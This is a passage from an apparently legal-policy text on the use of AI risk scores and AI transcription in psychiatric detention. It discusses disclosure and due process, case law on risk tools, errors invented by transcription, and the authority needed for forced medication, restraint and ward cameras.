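Before the system goes live, the policy committee should decide what result would make the hospital suspend it, such as reviewers catching fewer than 80% of the false flags planted to test them. After a year of use, when staff are accustomed to the score and the contract is up for renewal, the hospital can make almost any result look acceptable.

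## Giving the patient notice, reasons and a fair hearing

The patient can sometimes immediately spot an error that every reviewer missed. The man with schizophrenia knows whether he threatened his neighbours, and he may know that the police drove him to hospital only because no ambulance was free. But he cannot correct either point unless someone tells him the software counted it against him.

In US law, due process means the procedures the state must follow before or soon after taking away someone's liberty, including notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. The European Convention on Human Rights has similar requirements. Judges developed most of these rules before hospitals used predictive software, so lawyers have to work out how they apply to risk scores.

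### What to disclose

| What the patient and lawyer need | What they can do with it | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that staff used a system, and when | Ask who saw the output and whether it prompted the detention | *Vitek* (notice); Article 5(4) |
| The output in its original form | Compare it with the doctor's account of it | *Vitek* (hearing the state's evidence); Article 5(4) |
| The inputs about this patient | Find facts that are wrong, old or about someone else | *Mathews*; *Dun & Bradstreet* |
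| Known error rates, preferably from this hospital | Show how many people with the same score never do what it predicts | *Mathews* |
| The threshold | Check whether one wrong fact pushed the patient over it | *Mathews*; *Dun & Bradstreet* |
| What the clinician concluded independently | Test whether the case would stand without the score | *Vitek* (written reasons); Article 5(4) |

No court appears to have ordered a hospital to disclose everything in this table. The legal basis for disclosure is strongest for the AI system's output, which is evidence like any other if the doctor relied on it, and weakest for error rates, which many hospitals have never measured.

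Virginia's checklist was short and its questions were public, so Ellis Miles could prove that staff had miscounted his convictions. If a model had used 1,800 pieces of information and his lawyer had seen the total without the inputs, probably no one would have noticed the mistake.

#### Notice and a hearing in the United States

The leading case on notice is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vitek v. Jones* (1980). Larry Jones, imprisoned in Nebraska for robbery, set fire to his mattress in solitary confinement and burned himself severely. The state later moved him to a mental hospital. Nebraska law required only that a physician or psychologist find that he had a mental illness the prison could not properly treat.

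The Court held that a prison sentence does not authorise a state to classify someone as mentally ill and treat them by force without further safeguards. Jones was entitled to written notice, a hearing at which he could answer the state's evidence and question its witnesses, an independent decision-maker, and a written statement of the evidence and reasons. Four justices would also have required a lawyer for prisoners who could not afford one. Justice Powell, whose vote decided the point, thought qualified and independent help from a non-lawyer could be enough.

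Nebraska argued that the decision was medical, but the Court held that this did not justify denying due process. A hospital that refused to disclose a risk score because it was "a clinical matter" would be making much the same argument.

The purpose of notice has also changed. Rogers describes *Simon v. Craft* (1901), in which a sheriff had served notice on a widow facing a "lunacy petition". Her physician thought that attending court would harm her health, so she stayed away, and a guardian later sold her home. The Supreme Court found the notice sufficient because she had received it. By 1980 the Court expected notice to help the person understand what was happening and challenge it. A letter that mentioned only "clinical concerns" when a score had prompted the petition would do little to help with either.

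Disclosure also has to continue for as long as the detention does. In *Clark v. Cohen* (1986), a federal appeals court found a due process violation after a woman had protested her detention for more than 28 years without a hearing before anyone with authority to resolve the dispute. If a hospital recalculates a score to support each renewal, the patient needs the new score and an explanation of what changed.

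#### Article 5(4) of the European Convention

Article 5(4) entitles anyone in detention to have a court decide "speedily" whether the detention is lawful, and to be released if it is not. In *Nikolova v. Bulgaria* (1999), which concerned pre-trial detention, the European Court of Human Rights held that the two sides must be on an equal footing, and that they are not if the detainee's lawyer cannot see documents essential for challenging the detention. A score that influenced the doctor's opinion would normally be essential, though the Court has not yet had to decide the point.

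Article 5(2) separately requires the authorities to give reasons promptly. In *Van der Leer v. the Netherlands* (1990), the Court found a violation because a woman in a psychiatric hospital learned that she was under a detention order only when staff put her in isolation.

These rights have limits. In England, the tribunal can withhold a document from a patient if disclosure would probably cause serious harm and withholding it is proportionate. It can also let the patient's lawyer see the document but not the patient. This rule could properly protect the man's sister if her confidential phone call was one of the model's inputs. It would not justify withholding the model's error rates, which cannot identify anybody.

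#### The EU right to an explanation

The EU's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the credit agency would not properly explain the result.

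The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the agency had used and how, in a form an ordinary person could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. For the man with schizophrenia, such an explanation might read: "Your score was 8. If you had arrived with your sister instead of the police, it would have been 6, and we alert a doctor at 7."

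The credit agency also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A developer therefore cannot decide this itself by marking a document confidential.

The ruling covers decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which after *SCHUFA* can include a score that the decision-maker relies on heavily. Oddly, this means a patient has a strong right to an explanation of a score that doctors follow almost automatically, but may have no such right under data protection law if the doctors weigh the score properly. The patient would then have to rely on Article 5(4) and on the ordinary right to a copy of their personal data. Like *SCHUFA*, the ruling does not bind UK courts.

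Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part AI played in certain significant decisions. It covers listed uses, including emergency patient triage, but not software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A tool that ranks patients in an emergency department could therefore be covered while one that scores ward patients' risk of violence is not.

### Weighing an undisclosed score under *Mathews*

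US courts decide how much procedure is due with the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They consider the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

Suppose a psychiatrist tells the court that a patient is at "high risk of violence" without mentioning that this rating came partly from a model. The model gave him a score of 8, and the hospital's threshold for "high" is 7. In the hospital's tests, one in five patients above the threshold became violent.

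The man could lose his liberty, and possibly his job, home and reputation, and few interests weigh more in a civil case. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court called commitment "a significant deprivation of liberty" and recognised the stigma that can follow it.

Without disclosure, the risk of error is considerable. The judge may assume that "high risk" means violence is more likely than not, although four out of five such patients were never violent. The lawyer cannot discover that the model counted two police contacts, one of which was the man reporting a burglary at his own flat. If removing that contact lowers his score to 6, he never met the hospital's definition of "high risk". One page of information would reveal both problems, so the probable value of disclosing the score is large.

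The government has a strong interest in treating people and preventing violence, and disclosure does little to obstruct either. The hospital already has the score and the inputs, and printing them takes minutes. It could give the developer's confidential material to the patient's lawyer under a court order that forbids passing it on. Patients might learn to answer interview questions in ways that lower their scores, but they can't change their age or previous admissions.

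On this balance, a court should order disclosure of the model's output, inputs and threshold, along with any measured error rates. If the hospital has never measured error rates, it should tell the court. The case for disclosing source code is weaker, because a lawyer with a few days to prepare could do little with it, and test results are better evidence of how often the model is wrong. At the start of an emergency hold, even a short delay may be dangerous, so officers and doctors can act first and explain soon afterwards.

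One serious drawback is that doctors might respond by leaving the score out of their reports while still being influenced by it. A rule that applies only when a report mentions a score would reward that omission. The duty should therefore apply whenever the clinician or the person who began the case saw the output, which the software's access logs can usually show.

#### Someone who can use the information

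A patient who receives a page of error rates also needs help to understand it. Many states provide lawyers and independent experts to people facing commitment, but the Supreme Court has never held that the Constitution guarantees either to everyone, and Rogers describes both questions as unsettled.

Massachusetts provides both, but Kealy and Domzalski (2025), lawyers who defend patients against commitment there, show in *Involuntary Commitment* how little that can help patients in practice. Patients have a right to an initial postponement to prepare their defence, but they must stay in hospital while they wait, and postponements are usually too short to search properly for evidence. The evidence normally consists of testimony from the hospital's own expert and notes by ward staff. Kealy and Domzalski write from the patients' side, but a hospital's lawyer would probably agree about the timing.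 A patient's lawyer who first hears of a score at the hearing has almost no chance of testing it, so the hospital should disclose it with the petition.

*Ethics Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Violence Risk Assessment* (2020) proposes that forensic psychiatrists act as "translators" of algorithmic output for lawyers, judges and jurors. This would help, provided the patient has their own translator, because the hospital's psychiatrist has already decided that the patient should be detained and may never have seen the model's test results.

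### How courts have treated risk scores

Courts have generally let experts use risk scores but have objected when nobody could explain or verify them. Much of the case law comes from outside psychiatric detention.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) is the decision most favourable to secrecy. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after receiving a report that included his high scores on COMPAS, the commercial risk tool. The developer would not reveal how COMPAS weighted the answers about him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found no breach of due process, partly because Loomis could check those answers and partly because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

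The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports to include written warnings that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies have found disproportionate results for minorities, and that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population. The warnings are accurate but not very useful, because a judge who knows only that a score may be unreliable cannot tell how far to discount it.

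*Loomis* applies poorly to commitment, though a hospital could cite it. Loomis had pleaded guilty to crimes, and the judge could sentence him for those. In a commitment case, the prediction is a central part of what the state has to prove, so a secret score is much closer to secret evidence.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* is more useful to patients. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell, the state did not explain why in its notices, and it at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The claimants' lawyers later obtained the formula and found serious problems with the data behind it. In 2016 a federal judge held that both the notices and the unreliable budget tool violated due process. The due process argument should be stronger for someone who could lose their liberty than for these claimants, who could lose money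 for care. But this was a trial court decision, so other courts can decline to follow it.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, disputed whether five tools that the prison service used to assess him worked for Indigenous people like him. They included the Static-99, the checklist that Virginia had written into its statute. The service had known for years of concerns that such tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but had not done the research to find out. Canada's Supreme Court held that the service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to use accurate information.

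Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were biased, because the prison service had the duty to investigate. But he lost his constitutional claims, and the duty came from a Canadian prisons statute, so the case is only persuasive authority elsewhere. A lawyer for a Black patient could still use its reasoning, along with the Toronto study's finding that a model was less accurate for Black patients, to ask what a hospital has done to check its own tools for bias.

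In commitment cases, courts have mostly admitted actuarial evidence, meaning estimates based on how often people with similar characteristics reoffended. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *In re Commitment of Simons* (2004) that experts generally accepted such tools for assessing sexual offenders. New Jersey's highest court had reached a similar result in 2002. These rulings concerned published checklists that an expert could explain item by item in court, so they give much less support to a model whose developer keeps its method secret.

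#### When behaviour outweighed the statistics

A court that admits a score as evidence does not have to follow it. In *Commonwealth v. Squire* (2009), described by Riggs Romaine and Pinals, Virginia sought to commit Frankie Lee Squire, who was convicted of rape in 1994. Two experts testified that he had a mental abnormality or personality disorder and was likely to commit further sexual violence. Using the Static-99, they estimated his chance of reoffending within five years at 33% to 39%. One of them also used the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and estimated his chance of violent reoffending within seven years at 55%.

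No expert contradicted them, but the trial judge dismissed the case. Squire had spent about six years in the community since his first release and had been charged with offences there, but nobody had accused him of a sexual one. The judge could not say that Squire would "probably" offend sexually, and the Virginia Supreme Court upheld the decision.

The statistics were weaker than they may have sounded. A five-year risk of 33% to 39% means most people with the same score would not reoffend in that period, and the 55% figure covered violence of any kind. Both experts agreed that Squire's Static-99 score would have been the same in 1999 and 2008, so it could not reflect how he had behaved in between.

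A better statistical estimate would have moved towards the judge's view, so the case was not simply a victory of behaviour over statistics. Later research by Karl Hanson, one of the developers of the Static-99, and colleagues found that the risk of sexual reoffending falls by roughly half for every five years a person spends in the community without another offence. But the state could fairly have pointed out that many sexual offences never lead to a charge. A lawyer facing a high score should ask what the patient has done since the events it counts, and whether anything he did could have lowered it.

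### Proposed Rule 707

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party that calls an expert must show that the expert's methods are reliable, including any software behind the opinion. But US evidence law has a gap when someone without relevant expertise presents the AI output, such as a police officer or nurse who testifies that an app flagged the patient as dangerous.

A committee of federal judges and lawyers drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The version published in August 2025 would have applied the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Others disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it.

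*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft rule that refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires reasonable notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee did not recommend adopting the rule, and the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

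Rule 707 is therefore not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that the rule is more than three years away even if work resumes. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

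The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally cannot repeat what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition to statements by AI, which courts could then admit or exclude under the existing exceptions. Furman doubts that hearsay law fits, since its usual remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's approach is practical in that judges already apply hearsay rules every day. But those rules exempt many routine business records, and a hospital would probably argue that a score in a patient's file is one.

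Neither proposal would help most psychiatric patients much. Their cases are usually in state courts, which have their own rules, though many copy the federal ones. A psychiatrist also normally presents the score, so the rules on expert evidence already apply. A psychiatrist who is highly qualified to assess the patient may still not know whether the model is reliable. The patient's lawyer can use the existing rules to ask what the model predicts, over what period, and how often it has been wrong at that hospital.

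In England, the tribunal can admit evidence that an ordinary court would exclude, so the parties mostly argue about how much weight to give a score.

### Whether a group statistic can prove a case against one person

In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided how sure a court must be before it commits someone indefinitely. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him after he was arrested for threatening her. He admitted that he was mentally ill and did not contest the state's account of his past threats and assaults, but he disputed the conclusion that he was probably dangerous.

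The Court explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of a mistake between the two sides. In an ordinary civil case, a claimant only has to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true, so both sides share the risk about equally. That is unfair when one person could lose their liberty, so the Court required "clear and convincing" evidence. It did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because it doubted that a state could ever prove to that level that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous.

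States may set a higher standard. Massachusetts requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, according to Kealy and Domzalski, and its courts still commit people. This suggests the Court overestimated how hard that standard is to meet, although Kealy and Domzalski would add that judges there often commit people without enough evidence of danger. *Clear but Unconvincing* argues that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt everywhere. In England, the hospital must prove its case to the tribunal only on the balance of probabilities, so an uncertain score may count for more there.

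#### Two different probabilities

The commitment statute sets how likely the harm must be, and *Addington* separately sets how sure the court must be that the harm is that likely.

Suppose a well-tested tool puts the man in a group of whom 36% become violent within a year. If the statute requires that violence be more likely than not, 36% is too low, even if everyone is certain the figure is correct. If the statute requires only a "substantial risk", 36% might be enough, but the court must still be clearly convinced that the figure applies to him. In Massachusetts, the harm must also be likely within "days or weeks rather than in months", so a one-year estimate does not show whether he meets that standard.

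#### The case for relying on group figures

Every prediction about a person draws on experience of other people. A psychiatrist who testifies that a patient with certain symptoms is dangerous is also generalising from earlier patients, but from fewer of them and without a record of how often such predictions were right. A tested score at least has a known error rate. If courts rejected all evidence drawn from groups, they would have to reject most psychiatric opinion too, and the state could rarely detain anyone.

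The *Ethics Implications* article imagines an algorithm that gives a 19-year-old a 97% risk of an "imminent violent act" within a week. If that figure were accurate for people like him, it would be strange for a court to ignore it just because it was based on group data. In practice, no current tool comes close to that accuracy in predicting imminent violence.

#### The case against

The main objection is that a person belongs to many groups. The man with schizophrenia belongs to the group of people who arrive with the police, the group who have stopped their medication, and the group whose sisters will take them in. Each group has its own rate of violence. The developer chose which characteristics to include, and a different choice could have produced a different probability for the same man.

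A good estimate of a group's rate can be useful for decisions about its members, even though nobody can observe one person's "true" rate. In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated margins of error for individuals on two risk tools and found them so wide that the estimates were virtually meaningless. The statisticians Imrey and Dawid found this argument seriously mistaken in 2015. Their view is more convincing, because Hart, Michie and Cooke's reasoning would also rule out most statistical prediction in medicine.

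A further objection comes from a puzzle by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. If 501 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo did not pay, a court would not hold a randomly chosen spectator liable, even though he is more likely than not to have sneaked in, because the evidence does not concern anything he did. The objection is strong for past acts but weaker for commitment, which depends on a prediction of what a person will do. It still has some force, because the state should not take a person's liberty without any evidence from his own life.

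A group statistic can properly form part of clear and convincing evidence, but it should very rarely be enough alone. A violence score covers only one part of the legal test. The state also has to show that the group is the right one for this patient, which requires someone to examine him and look for ways he differs from it. For most current scores this question hardly arises, because the probability is too low or covers too long a period.

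### How an invented sentence reaches a tribunal

*Addington* accepted a lower standard of proof than criminal cases require, partly because "layers of professional review" would give many opportunities to correct a mistaken commitment. Repeated review doesn't provide that protection if every reviewer relies on the same false clinical note.

Hospitals and social services increasingly use software that records a conversation, transcribes it and drafts the note. The software sometimes adds things nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's transcription model Whisper in 2023 and found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts. Nearly 40% of the inventions were harmful in some way, for example because they added violence. In one case, a speaker talked about a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript included a knife and several killings. Inventions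 were more common when speakers paused for longer, which is worrying for patients who are sedated or struggling to organise their thoughts.

Newer transcription models are better, but the drafting step introduces errors too. Asgari and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked for a company that makes such a tool, had clinicians check nearly 13,000 sentences in AI-written clinical notes. About 1.5% of the sentences contained something unsupported by the conversation, and the software omitted about 3.5% of what was said. At that rate, ten notes of 50 sentences each would contain about seven unsupported sentences. Changing the model's instructions reduced the errors considerably, so a hospital cannot assume that its own product has the same error rate.

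The Ada Lovelace Institute (2026) interviewed social work staff at councils in England and Scotland who used AI transcription. Many valued saving time and being able to pay more attention to the person they were talking to. But one social worker described a summary that wrongly indicated suicidal thoughts. The interviews show that such errors occur, but they don't measure how often.

A single error could pass through the man's records like this:

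| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Interview | He says his neighbours told him they would come for him tonight |
| Draft note | The software writes that he told his neighbours he would come for them tonight |
| Signed note | A tired doctor skims the draft and signs it |
| Ward summary | A nurse shortens it to "threats to neighbours" |
| Risk score | The model counts a recent threat, and his score rises from 5 to 8 |
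| Tribunal report | The psychiatrist cites "a history of threats" and "a high violence score" |

The tribunal now has what looks like a doctor's observation, a nurse's record and an independent score, all of which come from one reversed sentence. The label showing that software drafted the note may have disappeared when the note was first copied.

Notes written by people contain errors and prejudices too. Kealy and Domzalski complain that ward staff regularly treat emotion or disagreement as a symptom. With AI-written notes, the software has at least made a recording that could settle a dispute about what was said. Some products delete the recording soon after drafting the note, to protect privacy. If a patient may be detained, the hospital should keep it securely until the hearing and any appeal are over.

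#### Tracing and correcting the error

A lawyer who suspects an invented statement can trace it in this order:

1. Find its first appearance. Search the records by date for the statement and its variants. If later entries add no new detail, such as a time, a place or a witness, they are probably copies.
2. Ask for the recording, the transcript, the unedited draft and the log of changes. The log may also show that the doctor signed the note 20 seconds after opening it.
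3. Ask the people who were there. The interviewer may remember the conversation, and the sister may have heard it.
4. Correct the original and every copy. The hospital should add a dated correction that shows what was wrong, and send it to everyone who received the statement, including the tribunal.
5. Recalculate any score that used it, and ask each clinician to give their opinion again without the false statement.

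After correcting a patient's note, hospitals often forget to review the scores and opinions based on it. The correction does not automatically change a score that software calculated from the note a week earlier, or the opinion of a psychiatrist who read it.

Data protection law can help correct an error, but it is usually too slow to do so before a hearing. Under the GDPR and its UK equivalent, a person can have inaccurate personal data corrected, normally within a month, and the organisation must generally tell anyone who received the data. US health privacy rules let a patient request an amendment, but the provider has 60 days to respond and can refuse if it considers the record accurate. An English tribunal must hear a section 2 case within seven days of the patient's application. The lawyer should raise the error with the clinician immediately and ask for a corrected report before the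 hearing.

If the recording no longer exists and the interviewer cannot remember the words, the tribunal should not treat the statement as proved just because it appears in several documents. The psychiatrist then has to explain what other evidence shows that the man is dangerous.

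## Authorising forced medication, restraint and ward monitoring

When a tribunal upholds a detention, it decides only that the patient must stay in hospital, not whether nurses may hold him down and inject him, lock him in a room alone or watch him through a camera while he sleeps. These measures affect his body and privacy as well as his freedom to leave, so each needs its own justification. Ward staff make such decisions daily, sometimes within minutes and without a hearing. This makes a program that flags patients of concern attractive, but it also makes the program's mistakes hard to catch in time.

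### Authority to medicate

Walter Harper was in prison for robbery in Washington State when he refused to keep taking antipsychotic drugs. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Washington v. Harper* (1990), Justice Kennedy wrote that a forced injection is "a substantial interference with that person's liberty", even for a prisoner. The drugs alter brain chemistry, and their side effects can be fatal.

The Court nevertheless allowed states to force these drugs on a seriously mentally ill prisoner, provided that he poses a danger to himself or other people and that the drugs serve his own medical needs. A violence score is evidence only of danger. Even a perfectly accurate score would not show that a drug would help the patient. In Harper's case, a psychiatrist had to prescribe the drug as treatment before the state could begin the procedure for overriding his refusal.

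That procedure took place inside the prison. A psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official heard the case, and they could approve the drugs only if the psychiatrist was in the majority. None of them could be treating Harper at the time. He had 24 hours' notice of the diagnosis and the reasons, could question staff, and had the help of an adviser who understood psychiatry. Washington's own supreme court had required a judge and "clear, cogent, and convincing" evidence, but the U.S. Supreme Court thought doctors could assess medical risks better than judges could. It trusted doctors partly because they observe patients often and have ethical duties to them, and these reasons do not support trusting a program.

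Justice Stevens objected that the policy let doctors medicate prisoners without asking whether the treatment was medically appropriate. His concern also applies to ward monitoring tools, which predict incidents, because a drug that prevents an incident may make the ward quieter without helping the patient.

*Harper* sets a minimum for prisons, and many states give hospital patients more protection. New York's highest court held in *Rivers v. Katz* (1986) that, except in emergencies, a judge must find that a patient lacks the capacity to decide about treatment before the hospital can force medication.

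A state may also want to medicate a defendant to make him fit for trial. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sell v. United States* (2003) concerned Charles Sell, a former dentist charged with fraud and attempted murder. The Court allowed forced medication for this purpose only if

- important government interests are at stake, such as trying a serious crime;
- the medication will significantly further them, and is unlikely to have side effects that make the trial unfair;
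- less intrusive treatments are unlikely to achieve the same result;
- the drugs are medically appropriate.

Judges should normally ask first whether the patient's dangerousness justifies the drugs, as in *Harper*. The answer depends partly on where the patient is. One psychiatrist thought Sell dangerous outside prison but "not necessarily" inside it, and the lower courts considered the danger he posed where he was held. A score that predicts violence after discharge is therefore of little use in deciding whether staff may medicate someone on a locked ward.

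European law also separates detention from treatment. In *X v. Finland* (2012), a hospital confined a woman and medicated her by force. Under Finnish law, the order to hospitalise her automatically authorised the medication. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private life, including bodily integrity. *Some good news, some interesting news, and an appeal for information!* (2012), a legal blog post, quotes the Court's concern that she could not "require a court to rule on the lawfulness" of the medication.

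More than nine years after the judgment became final, the Council of Europe noted that Finland still left decisions on forced medication solely to the treating doctors. The Council of Europe's *Finland* reports that the Council closed the case in March 2024, after Finland had introduced new safeguards. Finland lost again in the European Court of Human Rights' *H.H. v. Finland* (2025) because a patient had been unable to get an oral hearing on her committal and forced medication. A hospital that used software to choose a drug would need to let patients challenge that choice before someone outside the treating team.

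#### Second-opinion doctors

In England and Wales, the main outside check is the second-opinion appointed doctor (SOAD). The Care Quality Commission appoints SOADs in England, and Healthcare Inspectorate Wales does so in Wales. The SOAD consults a nurse and another professional involved in the patient's care who is neither a nurse nor a doctor, then decides whether the treatment is appropriate. The SOAD's certificate usually specifies the types of drug and the maximum dose. The Court of Appeal held in *Wooder* (2002) that a SOAD who approves treatment against a patient's will must give written reasons, which the patient can normally see.

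At present this check usually comes only after three months of medication. The tribunal can release a patient but cannot stop the medication, so a patient who objects to the treatment itself has to go to the High Court.

If the treating psychiatrist took the dose from a software recommendation, the second opinion appointed doctor (SOAD) needs to know that, and should work out what the patient needs before looking at the recommendation.

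### The US rule on restraint and seclusion

Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, must follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* on patients' rights. Restraint includes holding or strapping a patient, and using a drug to manage behaviour or restrict movement if the drug is not a standard treatment or dosage for the patient's condition. Seclusion means confining a patient alone in a room against their will. The table lists the main requirements for restraining or secluding a patient because of violent or self-destructive behaviour.

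| Requirement | Consequence for a ward tool |
|---|---|
| Staff may act only to ensure someone's immediate physical safety, after finding that less restrictive measures would not work | A forecast for the next 24 hours does not establish immediate danger |
| A physician or other licensed practitioner responsible for the patient must order it, with authority under hospital policy and state law | Software cannot give the order |
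| Nobody may write the order as a standing order or "as needed" | An automatic trigger may be unlawful |
| A physician, other licensed practitioner or trained registered nurse must see the patient face to face within one hour | Sensor readings do not count |
| Each order lasts at most four hours for adults, two for ages 9 to 17 and one for younger children, and staff can renew it for up to 24 hours in total | The software cannot extend it |
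| A physician or other licensed practitioner must see and assess the patient before writing a new order after 24 hours | A high score is no substitute for the visit |
| Staff must stop as early as possible, whatever time the order allows | A score that stays high does not justify using the full four hours |

States can impose stricter limits, but the definition of a drug restraint leaves a gap. If a hospital describes a sedating injection as standard treatment, the restraint rule does not apply, and the hospital instead needs consent or separate authority to give it.

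### Whether an automatic trigger is a standing order

Suppose a hospital tells nurses to give a sedating injection, at a dose that counts as a restraint, whenever a patient's score reaches 6. This works like a standing order, which a clinician writes in advance for staff to carry out whenever a condition arises. In both cases, someone makes the decision before the episode begins, and no practitioner makes one when it happens.

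The hospital could reply that the model calculates each patient's risk from that day's data, whereas a standing order treats everyone alike. This might be more individual than a 3 a.m. phone order from a doctor who has never met the patient. The hospital could add that the rule does not ban written procedures. The preamble to the 2006 version treats protocols and standing orders under separate headings (Federal Register, 2006), and federal inspectors ask whether a hospital's restraint protocols are consistent with the regulation.

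The first reply fails because as-needed orders are banned. A doctor who writes "sedate Mr Jones if he becomes agitated" has thought about Mr Jones individually, but the rule still forbids the order. A practitioner must decide that this particular episode calls for restraint, and a model cannot meet that requirement by using more data. The point about protocols is correct but does not help much, because a protocol can set out how nurses should assess a patient and whom they should call, but it does not replace the order.

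The analogy is therefore sound for a trigger that leads directly to restraint, although no court is known to have ruled on one. It does not cover an alert that calls a doctor to the patient. But if the doctor approves every alert by phone within seconds, the trigger is effectively automatic. Inspectors have no new instructions on this. *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, does not include the entries on restraint orders in its list of changes.

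### Systems that predict, watch and adjust

A patient who consents to one of these systems has not thereby consented to everything staff do with its output. The table lists the authority for each system separately from the power to stop it.

| System | Consent or authority for using it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily aggression prediction | Usually the hospital's general authority to use records for care, without specific consent | Staff can disregard a score and managers can withdraw the tool; patients usually cannot opt out |
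| Camera in a bedroom | The patient's consent, or a justified decision about a patient who cannot give it | The patient by withdrawing consent, the clinical team, or a court |
| Pill that reports ingestion | Consent to the drug and, separately, to sharing the data | The patient, by removing the patch or ending the sharing |
| Self-adjusting stimulation or sedation | Consent to the device and to its range of settings; without consent, legal authority for that treatment | The clinician who programs it, and the patient if the device has a patient control |

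#### Predicting aggression

Most violence risk tools in daily use are checklists. For the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA), nurses record whether a patient has shown each of seven signs, such as irritability or verbal threats, in the past 24 hours. Moscovici, Farrokhi and colleagues (2024), in *Violence risk prediction in mental health inpatient settings*, analysed 88,124 scores from 3,819 patients at a Toronto hospital. The scores predicted violent incidents, which included verbal aggression, with an AUC of 0.73. Even the highest scores preceded an incident only about 5% of the time.

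In *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events* (2026), Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues tested a machine-learning alternative called PRIME at Waypoint, a psychiatric hospital in Ontario. Each day it uses up to a week of a patient's records to predict whether an adverse event, such as self-harm or violence, will occur within 24 hours. They trained it on records from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on 900 patients from 2024.

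PRIME had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.61 for the DASA on the same data. The comparison favours PRIME, because the test included self-harm and the DASA predicts only aggression. PRIME identified only about 30% of the events, down from about 75% in the earlier tests that the researchers used to choose the model. A buyer should ask why this share fell.

The researchers describe the model's probabilities as well calibrated and report a Brier score of 0.036. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. But only about 4% of the daily records preceded an event, and a model that gave every patient a 4% risk every day would score roughly 0.042. Most of the low score therefore comes from the rarity of the events.

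For Black and First Nations patients, PRIME found 16% of events. These figures are imprecise because the test included only 73 Black and 19 First Nations patients. Missing events is the opposite error from the earlier Toronto model's excess false positives for Black patients, so a hospital cannot assume it knows which way a new tool will be biased.

Dolatabadi and colleagues have not yet tried PRIME in live care. They plan to use it to flag patients as high risk or not, which would hide the difference between a patient just above the threshold and one far above it. A flag might be reason enough for a nurse to spend half an hour with a patient, but PRIME is not accurate enough for a flag to justify a forced injection.

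#### Cameras in bedrooms

Oxevision is the best-known camera system in English psychiatric wards. An infrared-sensitive camera in the bedroom detects movement and measures pulse and breathing, and staff can view short clips. Supporters say it lets nurses check that a patient is alive at night without opening the door and waking them. In 2020, Appenzeller and colleagues reviewed 16 articles on video surveillance in psychiatry. They saw some merit in night-time use but found no good evidence for cameras as a security measure.

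Patients and former patients founded the campaign Stop Oxevision to have the system removed. They object to cameras in rooms where people undress, say that some patients never gave meaningful consent, and fear that staff will look at a screen when they should visit the room. For someone who has survived abuse, a camera above the bed can be harmful. NHS England's 2025 principles on digital technology in mental health wards oppose blanket use and call for individual decisions and consent.

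Detention does not supply that consent. If a patient lacks the capacity to decide, staff still need a lawful reason, and under Article 8 the monitoring must be necessary and proportionate for that person. In one English case, a court allowed a camera in the bedroom of an autistic man who harmed himself, because constant staff presence would have been more intrusive. The court required a judge to review the arrangement regularly. The service also had to remove the cameras it had put in other bedrooms, even though they were not switched on.

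The US regulation that governs restraint in hospitals also gives patients a right to personal privacy. But if staff restrain and seclude a patient at the same time, they must monitor that patient continually, face to face or by both video and audio from close by.

Bedroom cameras can also distort a diagnosis. A patient who complains that people are watching her in her bedroom may sound paranoid to a doctor who does not know about the camera. Anyone who records such a complaint should also record whether the bedroom had a camera.

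#### Pills that report ingestion

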